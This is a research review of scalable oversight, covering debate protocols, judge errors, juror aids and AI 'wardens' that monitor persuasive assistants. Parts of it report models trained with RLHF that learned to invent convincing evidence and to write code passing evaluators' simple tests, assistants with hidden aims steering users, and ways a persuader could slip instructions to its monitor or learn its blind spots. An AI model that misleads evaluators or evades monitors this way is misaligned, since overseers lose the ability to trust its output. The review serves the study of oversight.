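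The researchers trained small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. For reading, they tried two reward models, one that imitated the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI systems. For programming, they first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

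| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models' accuracy barely improved. With the imitated verdicts, evaluators did worse than chance.

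The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two versions of the reading task, and for 90% of the programmers. Because the time limits never changed, the experiment shows how training affected hurried people's verdicts, but not how much of the harm a longer limit would have prevented.

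When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, the models' errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore a reward shaped by people's weaknesses, not reinforcement learning itself.

### How the trained models misled people

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Asked about open-access journals, it made up a passage with figures for how much open access would add to national economies. An evaluator who agreed with the answer cited those figures as a reason. The quotation check from Khan and colleagues' debates would have caught the invented passage almost immediately, but not the genuine passages that the model sometimes quoted selectively.

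The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which the model had learned to pass. In one pair of incorrect programs, the one written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before training, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

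Three tests chosen at random from the benchmark would have exposed the later program about 98% of the time (1 − 0.268³) and the earlier one about 80% of the time. The evaluator missed the worse program because people tend to write simple tests, which that program passed. Extra minutes would help only if evaluators used them to try unusual inputs rather than to write more simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically, using a probe that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had identified deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did little better than guessing here.

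These models are now old, and the closest later work measured what a model claims rather than what people believe. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B by telling it whether a feature was positive, negative or unknown. After RLHF, the model made more positive claims that this information didn't support, and the increase was largest when the truth was unknown. Nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human tests using a newer model. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but we don't know whether people would find the remaining ones easier or harder to catch in three minutes.

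### Fewer claims or more minutes

Giving a judge more time and limiting what the advocate can write are both remedies for haste, and the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues show why they might have similar effects. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the unconstrained AI made 37 claims, or one about every 23 seconds, while the constrained AI's 12 claims would allow 70 seconds each. These figures are rough because participants also had to read and reply in that time, and 14 minutes is an average across conditions.

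Suppose a judge hears 37 claims, three in ten of them false, and needs one minute to check each. In 14 minutes the judge can check 14 claims. About 7 of the remaining 23 are false, and they can influence the verdict unchecked. If there were only 12 claims, the judge could check them all in that time. Checking all 37 would take 23 more minutes, which adds up to about 383 hours for a developer who needs 1,000 verdicts.

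The delay may have helped as well. Over an average of 6.4 turns, the constrained AI's slow replies gave participants nearly ten minutes to think about what they had already read. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to evaluate claims and think of objections. But opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human advocates'.

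The trial results could also have explanations that have little to do with checking. More claims might raise the chance that a participant meets the one argument they find convincing, or participants might treat the number of claims as a sign that the advocate is right. Limiting the number of claims would make the advocate less persuasive under any of these explanations. But it would substitute for giving judges more time only to the extent that the unlimited advocate was winning with claims the judges could not check.

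A limit also removes true claims, and the advocate decides which ones to leave out. Giving judges more time keeps all the information but helps only those who use it. Some judges in Michael and colleagues' debates stopped after one round.

Advocates can also partly offset a word limit by making each claim shorter. The constrained AI wrote about a sixth as many words per conversation as the unconstrained one, but made a third as many claims. Compression may favour the false side, because a false claim can be much shorter than its refutation. If each false claim takes 10 words and each refutation takes 50, a liar with 100 words can make ten claims, and an honest opponent with the same limit can answer only two. Limiting the number of claims would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as one claim.

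Any limit must also be enforced. Carro and colleagues stated theirs in the debaters' instructions, along with a ban on closing summaries. This may be enough for a model that follows instructions, but an advocate trained to win would have a reason to exceed the limit unless software cut it off.

### An experiment on the judge's time

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly varies how long people have to judge an AI debate. Such an experiment should also vary the number of claims and use questions with known answers. For example, judges might have 10 or 30 minutes for a debate with 12 or 36 claims in total. The table shows how much time they would have for each claim.

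| | 12 claims | 36 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 150 seconds | 50 seconds |

If only time per claim mattered, judges would be equally accurate in the two conditions that allow 50 seconds for each. If they were more accurate with 36 claims and 30 minutes, the limit on claims would be excluding useful information. If they were less accurate, the number of claims would be misleading them even when they had time to check each one.

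The experimenters would need about 350 verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% between any two conditions. That would take roughly 470 hours of judging, about three times as much as Wen and colleagues' study. Judges would have to stay for the whole period, because if they chose their own time, they would probably spend longest on the hardest questions, which could make extra time look harmful.

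The experimenters should also train one advocate against hurried judges and another against patient ones. An advocate trained only against hurried judges learns to exploit hurried people's mistakes. Patient judges might catch its tricks easily, and the experimenters would then overestimate how much extra time helps against an advocate that has adapted to patient judges.

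## Reducing a dispute to one step the judge can check

Some claims need thousands of supporting steps, and limiting what advocates may write doesn't reduce that number. In recursive debate, the judge checks only one of those steps. The advocates divide the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat this until they reach a disputed claim that a lay person can verify.

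### One path through a large argument

Suppose the question is whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and everyone accepts that it does if most of 99 published studies soundly show a benefit. One advocate says yes and claims that 66 of them do. The debate might continue like this:

1. The opponent picks one of the 66 studies and denies that it shows a benefit.
2. The first advocate makes three smaller claims about it: the researchers assigned students to caffeine or a placebo at random, nearly all the students finished, and the caffeine group scored higher.
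3. The opponent disputes the third claim.
4. The first advocate has to point to the scores, which average 71 for caffeine and 74 for the placebo.

The judge sees that 71 is not higher than 74 and decides for the opponent. Under the rules, whoever loses the last claim loses the whole debate, so an advocate has to be right about everything it asserts.

If the main claim is false, at least one of the claims supporting it must be false too, and the same holds at every level below. An opponent who can recognize the false claims can follow them down to one that the judge can check. If the main claim is true, an honest advocate can defend it using only true claims. If each claim has ten supporting claims, there are a million small claims six levels below the main claim, and the judge checks only one of them. The dispute over a single pixel in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues worked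 the same way.

### Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI looked for procedures that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. In the team's debates about physics problems, people played both the advocates and the judges. The team accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could reason carefully but knew less physics than the advocates.

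Early on, liars made vague claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The caffeine advocate might call a study "sound" and, when pressed, say this only meant a journal had published it. The team addressed this with cross-examination. With AI advocates, a developer can save a copy of the advocate each time it makes a claim, and the opponent can later ask that copy whether a study without a placebo group counts as sound. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has come under attack, so it can't adapt its answer. People can't be copied, so for human debates the team proposed bringing in a debater's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim.

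Cross-examination catches liars who change their story, but by 2020 the team had found that liars could also win with a consistent one. They could use an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false answer, with a fatal error that neither advocate can locate. The team built examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. It had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the examples show that people can construct such arguments but not how often they would succeed.

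To defend a false claim F, a dishonest advocate can pick a statement A that both advocates consider about 50% likely, then claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest advocate can't tell which. The dishonest advocate can keep splitting each claim in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and no one knows which, checking ten steps at random finds it 1% of the time. The judge would have to check 500 to have an even chance. The judge can't just distrust every long argument, because some true answers need one, and a dishonest opponent can attack those by insisting that there must be an error somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, a judge who checks ten steps will almost always find all ten correct.

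Locating the error can be extremely hard even for an expert. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known not to be prime, so it has a prime factor no larger than its square root. A liar could split the range up to the square root in half and claim that neither half contains a prime factor. An advocate who could always tell which claim was false could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand choices. Much of modern encryption depends on such factors being extremely hard to find.

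### Estimating every step

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a procedure, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which the opponent does not have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it considers wrong, and the two continue with that claim until a person can judge what remains. The prover gains by exposing bad estimates, and the estimator gains by giving good ones.

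If a false argument has 1,000 necessary steps, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Multiplying these probabilities, treating the steps as independent, gives the whole argument only a 37% chance. The estimator has rejected the conclusion without identifying the false step. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it can't point to an estimate that is clearly wrong.

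However, the estimator could use the same numbers to reject a true argument of 1,000 steps. The honest prover would have to show that a step is certain instead of 99.9% likely, which is too small a difference to demonstrate. The procedure therefore has to assume that arguments are stable, meaning that their conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps fails this test. The claim that 66 of 99 studies show a benefit passes it, because lowering each estimate slightly would still leave a majority. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the assumption is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because without it the procedure still discourages dishonesty but may not reward a true answer.

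Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that, once both systems have learned to play well, honesty is the better strategy even against a dishonest system with similar computing power. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it allows dishonest answers on a few of them.

It can also be hard to know whether an argument is stable. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But as *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out, the procedure's inventors acknowledge that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", which include the human judge. If most of the 99 caffeine studies used the same faulty memory test, that flaw could invalidate dozens of them at once.

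Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models this way in *When Debate Fails*. They used copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on QuALITY reading questions, with larger AI models replacing the human judge. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and did not become more truthful. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size is not the only reason, because training may never reach the honest strategies that the theory predicts. They may be right, but their estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability even before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable models.

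### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. After the first advocate divides a claim into smaller ones, the opponent can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of the smaller claims to dispute.

Li and colleagues also use the example of what a majority of published papers support. If the caffeine claim is false, at most 49 of the 99 studies support it. An advocate who says 66 do must be wrong about at least 17, so an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. With ten independent picks, the opponent would find at least one about 94% of the time, compared with 1% for ten checks of the obfuscated argument.

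An advocate who says that only 50 of the 99 studies support a claim could be wrong about just one of them. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find the error, so the rules let the opponent win by pointing out that the argument is fragile. This also means an honest advocate can't use the argument even when exactly 50 studies do support the claim.

Each added level makes a single run less likely to expose a false claim. With three levels like the first, a false claim has 99³, or nearly a million, small claims beneath it, and a single run leads to a false one with a probability of about (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The opponent would need 191 runs for a 95% chance of exposing the liar. Each run takes one human judgment, so this is far less work than checking every small claim. With ten levels, though, the same chance would take about three million runs.

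Li and colleagues proved that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other side does. This is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers. They also proved that no procedure can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts. They have not tested the procedure on models or people.

### Counting the judge's effort

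*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits, or single yes-or-no entries, the judge must read in the question and the debate record. The record can be as long as the advocates like.

Suppose the advocates disagree about the result of a computation with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) elementary operations. The first advocate writes down the result of every operation, and the opponent names one that is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus the operation's two inputs and its claimed result at one bit each, for a total of 23. Doubling the number of operations adds only one bit to what the judge reads.

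Their main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so making a question a thousand times longer adds only a fixed number of bits. No procedure can do much better when the answer depends on every part of the question, because the judge needs roughly that many bits to be able to look at any part of it.

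This theorem assumes that the advocates have unlimited computing power and can always find the error, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. It also assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly. A lay judge may spend an hour trying to understand one entry and still get it wrong.

### When people misjudge the last step

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. When a dispute depends on one small claim, a single mistake about that claim is enough to get the whole dispute wrong.

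Suppose the last step in the caffeine debate is "The caffeine group improved significantly and the placebo group did not, so caffeine helped more than the placebo." This inference is a fallacy, although it is short and sounds obvious. The caffeine group may have gained 5 points and the placebo group 4, with the threshold for statistical significance between them. A liar who knows that people accept this inference can steer every dispute about a study toward it.

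Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) have called for solutions to this form of judge hacking. In Carro and colleagues' summary, the three argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest advocates win recursive debates. As with majority votes, asking more people does not correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

Repeating the debate can even make an honest advocate more likely to lose. If a single lost run means defeat, the advocate has to win all 191 runs in the procedure of Li and colleagues. With a judge who errs at random on 1% of the final claims, the advocate would win them all only 15% of the time. A dishonest opponent can improve its odds further by choosing claims that people tend to misjudge.

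Evidence on how well people judge isolated steps is limited. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each participant saw only one step of an argument. Participants flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested rhetorical techniques that shifted people's verdicts on whole debates, but nobody appears to have measured whether these techniques work as well on a single step.

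AI judges also fail after an advocate has identified the error. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Eleven of the mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic, and the losing advocate had often identified the error correctly.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries as a remedy, on theoretical grounds. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues provide some support, since they found that discussion helped diverse AI panels but not uniform ones. However, the advocates in their study argued for fixed statements, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury withstand the worst claim a dishonest advocate can steer the debate to, which is much harder than doing well on average.

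UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests changing the debate instead of the judge. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that no one knows which ones. The opponent may therefore write a rule that selects up to 1% of questions, and replace the human answers to those questions with its own. The first advocate can win only with an argument that still holds whichever answers the opponent replaces. UK AISI expects this to work for advocates with unlimited computing power but is less sure about realistic ones.

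It is unclear what the 1% should refer to. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but advocates trained to win may steer debates toward those questions. If half of all debates ended on one of them, the judge would get half of all debates wrong. A developer can observe which questions trained advocates put to the judge, but it can't easily measure how often people get them wrong when nobody knows the true answers. UK AISI suggests estimating this by giving some of the questions to teams with more expertise and time.

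### Letting the advocates agree

In a debate, neither side may concede, so the judge always has to settle a disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the models change their answers. Two models start with different answers to a question, at least one of which is correct. In each round they identify the crux, the premise or inference on which their disagreement depends, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the verdict.

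Jiang and colleagues tested this with AI judges on three sets of expert-level questions. The judges averaged 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% in standard debate, which is about what they would get by guessing between the two answers. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 percentage points.

They also proved that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with this method as with debate if the models' confidence matches how often they are right. The proof assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the models agree on. Suppose they agree on 80% of the questions and are right about three quarters of those. A judge who guesses on the rest scores 60% + 10% = 70%, and one who gets all the rest right scores 80%. Most of the accuracy comes from the models, as it did when people deferred to GPT-4.

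This makes the method much more useful for getting better answers from honest models than for supervising models that might deceive. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both methods. But debate at least gives one side a reason to attack a false answer, whereas the judge hears no objection if two dishonest models agree on one.

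### A series of checks on one model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a method that doesn't need a second advocate. A person asks one model for details that support its claim and checks them one at a time. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

The method needs upper limits on two error rates in every round. The first is how often a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model says. The second is how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A false claim can pass a round only through one of these errors, so the two limits together bound how often that happens.

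For example, a person can check a claimed matrix product by multiplying both it and the original matrices by the same random list of zeros and ones, then comparing the results. This takes much less work than the full multiplication and misses a wrong product at most half of the time. If the person makes mistakes in 1% of checks, a false claim passes each round at most 51% of the time. Seven rounds reduce that to 0.51⁷, or 0.9%. A true claim passes all seven at least 0.99⁷, or 93%, of the time, assuming the model always answers adequately.

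The next table shows how many checks would keep the acceptance of false claims below 1% if people made more mistakes.

| Human error per check | Checks needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 0.9% | 93% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

Human error therefore does most of its damage to true claims, because every extra check is another chance to reject one by mistake.

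The method also needs checks that are likely to expose an error. The article's example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random misses the conflict 95% of the time. The organizer would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of accepting the bad schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker. An obfuscated argument presents the same problem on a larger scale.

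The error limits are mathematically proven, but they hold only if the two bounds for each round are correct. The simulations used AI models as both prover and verifier on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. For some pairs of models but not all, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the prover to defend. No people took part, so the error rates in the table are assumptions. A developer would have to measure them for each kind of check with the people who will carry it out.

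## Notes, instructions and AI warnings as aids to the judge

One way to reduce a judge's mistakes is to help the judge directly, without changing the arguments. Courts have done this for decades by letting jurors take notes, question witnesses and hear the law before the evidence. More recently, researchers have given people a second AI system that warns them about the one trying to persuade them.

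### Notes, questions and early instructions

In *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, Heuer and Penrod (1988) randomly allowed or forbade jurors to take notes and ask questions in 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. A second experiment, described in *The Jury Expert*, extended the test to state and federal courts in 33 states. Jurors, trial judges and lawyers filled in questionnaires after each trial.

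Taking notes had little measurable benefit for jurors. It made jurors in Wisconsin more satisfied with the trial, but *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), the researchers' summary of both experiments, reports no gain in satisfaction and no better recall. Notes did not distract jurors or give note-takers undue influence during deliberations.

Jurors asked only 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, or less than one an hour. Asking questions helped them understand the evidence and settled some of their doubts, but did not help them get to the truth. These conclusions rest on what people reported afterwards, because nobody knew the correct verdicts.

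Mock-jury researchers can get closer to measuring accuracy by building a case in which some decisions are clearly better than others. In *Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial* (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1994), 192 people heard a two-hour recording of a lawsuit against a chemical company by four plaintiffs whose injuries differed in severity. Jurors who took notes distinguished better between the plaintiffs when assigning liability and compensation, and they recalled more of the relevant evidence.

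Mock jurors who took notes did almost equally well whether or not they could consult them when deciding. The benefit therefore seems to come from writing things down rather than from having a record, so judges of AI debates may gain from taking notes even though they usually have the full transcript. Other mock-jury studies also consistently find that note-takers remember more, according to Lorek (2019). It isn't clear why the field experiments found no such effect, though differences between real trials could easily hide a modest one.

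Early instructions had a similar record. In *Juror Competence in Civil Trials* (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1993), mock jurors who heard the law before the evidence distinguished clearly between more and less deserving plaintiffs, while those who heard it afterwards did not. The study had only 48 participants. *Instructing Jurors* (Heuer and Penrod, 1989) found that early instructions in the Wisconsin trials did not improve recall or reduce confusion, but did help jurors follow legal guidelines and made them more satisfied.

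Early instructions may also backfire when the evidence is hard. In the second study in *Nominal and interactive groups* (Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues, 1995), early instructions encouraged more systematic thinking when the testimony was in simpler language, but seemed to bring out a bias toward the plaintiff when it was technically difficult. For a judge with a skill gap, the evidence is difficult, and knowing in advance what to decide does not help the judge follow it.

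### Teaching jurors what to look for

A general warning to be careful appears to help less than an explanation of what can go wrong. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) tested both on 411 British adults, who read a short murder case that depended almost entirely on two eyewitnesses. In the strong version, both witnesses identified the defendant immediately and independently. In the weak version, one identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. Eight memory experts reviewed the weak version, and all thought the defendant was not guilty.

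Before the case, some participants read a basic direction from the trial judge, which warned that honest and convincing witnesses can be wrong. Others read a "training" direction, which explained how false memories arise and gave examples from research. The basic direction did not significantly change verdicts. The table shows the share of guilty verdicts with the training direction and with no direction.

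| Evidence | No direction | Training direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Strong | 72.1% | 73.3% |

The jurors apparently learned to doubt the flawed testimony without doubting all testimony. Courts hope for this effect from opposing experts and often don't get it. However, the test of whether the direction's effect differed between weak and strong evidence fell short of significance (p = .096). The direction also described the kinds of error in the weak version, whereas someone training judges of AI advocates would not know in advance which flaw to describe.

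Better assessments of testimony don't always lead to different verdicts. In *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023), LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues showed a mock trial to 641 people, some of whom first watched an educational video about forensic science. Those who watched the video rated an expert as less credible when the testimony was poor than when it was good, while the others rated the expert about the same in both cases. But the video had no effect on verdicts, and special instructions after the trial had no effect at all.

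Training people to recognize manipulation has the same limitation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. The training did not help them tell truth from falsehood unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. There is even less evidence on training judges of AI debates. Khan and colleagues gave their judges calibration training but had no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell how much it helped.

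Checklists that would require trial judges to consider every relevant factor before ruling are still mainly a proposal. A debate judge's checklist might include whether each side had answered the other's main point and whether the judge had checked the decisive quotation. The idea is plausible because reminder systems have reduced doctors' diagnostic errors. But a judge can defeat a checklist by deciding the case on one or two factors and filling in the rest to match.

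### A second AI that watches the conversation

An AI aid can respond to what an advocate writes, whereas people who design training and checklists have to predict what the advocate will do. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested such an aid in *LLM Wardens*. Their "warden" is a language model that reads a user's conversation with another AI. After each of that AI's messages, the warden either sends the user a private note of two or three sentences or stays silent. It cannot block or change the other AI's messages.

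The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each made decisions in four scenarios after talking to an AI assistant:

- which of two candidates to hire;
- which files a coding assistant could access while building a website;
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board;
- which of three simulated funds to invest in.

The assistant was honest in two of the four scenarios, chosen at random. In the other two it had a hidden aim, such as steering the user toward a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants had a warden throughout and others never did. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

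Users made the choice the persuader wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. For hiring it fell by 19 points, which was not statistically significant. Some users would have made these choices without any persuasion, so 65.4% overstates how many people the persuader misled. The difference between users with and without a warden does not have this problem.

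The warden also made people too cautious with honest assistants, lowering the share who made the appropriate decision by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. The harm was milder with file access, because users typically offered a single file or pasted in the text instead of refusing to help.

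Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common hidden persuaders are. If 10 conversations in 1,000 involved one, a warden with these average effects would prevent about 4 bad decisions and cause about 85. It would prevent as many as it caused if about one conversation in five involved a hidden persuader. In 1,000 consultancies, half of them with an advocate for the false answer, it would prevent 175 errors and cause 43. These calculations treat all bad decisions as equally harmful, although giving a malicious program access to all of one's files could be much worse than hiring the second-best candidate. The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain because it comes from only about 240 conversations.

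To find out how capable a warden has to be, Wachowiak and colleagues ran simulations in which AI models also played the users. They used 14 scenarios and seven model families, with the strongest model in each family as the persuader and the weakest as the user.

| Warden | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the user | 13.5% |
| Mid-level model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the persuader | 10.8% |

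Even the weakest wardens therefore provided most of the protection. But the simulated users followed warnings about persuaders much more closely than people did, and the loss with honest assistants was larger, at 14.8 points. The simulations are better evidence of how well wardens detect manipulation than of how much they would help people.

A weak warden can succeed against a cleverer persuader because this kind of manipulation often leaves visible signs. One persuader asked for access to the user's entire home directory to build a simple website, and another appealed to guilt and peer pressure. But an advocate who calmly defends a false mathematical proof may leave no such signs, and a warden that can't follow the proof would then have nothing to report.

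In this experiment, detecting manipulation was enough to identify the wrong choice, because every assistant with a hidden aim promoted a wrong choice. That was not true in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, where the manipulative side was right half of the time. A debate warden would therefore have to identify errors as well as manipulative tactics, which makes its job much closer to a critic's.

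Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar benefit from live warnings. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that sometimes used manipulative techniques, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Warnings during the conversation reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce it. Requiring a written response to each live warning didn't either, perhaps because the extra work was distracting. With only about 30 people in each group, the study was too small to establish which design is best.

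Participants rarely recognized the manipulation themselves, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. This is useful if the warnings are correct, but it means people may be following them without understanding why.

### AI labels and warnings about persuasion

A simpler aid is a label that tells people an AI wrote the message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points (95%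 confidence interval about −1.7 to 2.0), even though nearly everyone believed the label.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it, so changes in attitude are better evidence of persuasion.

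Labels also fail to reduce persuasion in conversation, probably because people already know the chatbot is an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. At least 98% of people in each group knew they had talked to an AI.

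A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. This roughly halved the effect, to 6.3 points. However, the accuracy of such a disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that writes it.

A general warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers and users can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

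However, a warning can weaken persuasion without improving judgment. Suppose an undecided judge's confidence in the true answer would rise from 50% to 62% after hearing an advocate for it, or fall to 38% after hearing an advocate for the false answer. A warning that halved both shifts would leave the judge at 56% or 44%, less confident but giving the same verdicts. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether their warning makes people more discerning or only more sceptical. In a debate, a warning adds even less, because the judge already knows that both advocates are arguing for assigned answers.

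### Trusting the aid

The main objection to AI aids is that they give the judge another advocate to evaluate. A lay judge who can't tell whether the first AI is right may be no better at telling whether the warden is. Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, although it sometimes warned people about honest assistants. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which mistaken monitors led people away from accurate information. A warden with a hidden aim could do this deliberately, and users might be less suspicious of it because they think it is on their side.

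A warden can also do harm by making people feel safe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) calls this a "protective honeypot". The interface points out manipulation, but its presence suggests that continuing the conversation is safe when the user would do better to leave. A debate judge can't leave, but might be less careful when the warden gives no warning. UK AISI lists as an open question whether people who rate AI outputs tend to ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it uncritically. The experiments in which people deferred to GPT-4 suggest that raters may follow such help when a question is too hard for them to check.

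The best reply is that a warden, like a critic, can point to something the judge can check, so the judge need not take the warning on trust. In the investment task, for example, one warden reminded a user to rely on their own calculation of expected returns, which the persuader was trying to play down. In the simulations, persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden gave reasons for its warnings than when it could send only a fixed alert. Nobody has tested this difference on people, and it would disappear if the explanation were as hard to follow as the original argument.

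A developer can also measure how reliable a warden is without knowing the answers to the questions. The developer can give some assistants hidden aims, leave others honest, and count how often the warden misses a persuader or accuses an honest assistant. Rewarding the warden for avoiding both errors would give it a reason to stay silent when nothing is wrong, whereas an opponent in a debate gains only by attacking. But these tests cover only the kinds of manipulation that the developer thinks of.

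The reply also requires the warden to be independent of the persuader. Like an AI judge, a warden from the same model family as the persuader may share its blind spots and overlook its false arguments. The human experiment used two Google models, so it could not show how much a more independent warden would help.

The warden and the assistant must also have separate incentives. A company that earns money from an assistant's recommendations has a reason to make its warden lenient. Even a warden from another company could become unreliable if its training rewarded users' approval, since users may prefer reassurance to accurate warnings.

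The two systems must also be unable to coordinate, which is hard to ensure when the warden has to read everything the persuader writes. A persuader could hide instructions to the warden in its messages, much as Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to impersonate its judge. If a developer trained the persuader with the warden monitoring it, the persuader could learn which arguments the warden misses.

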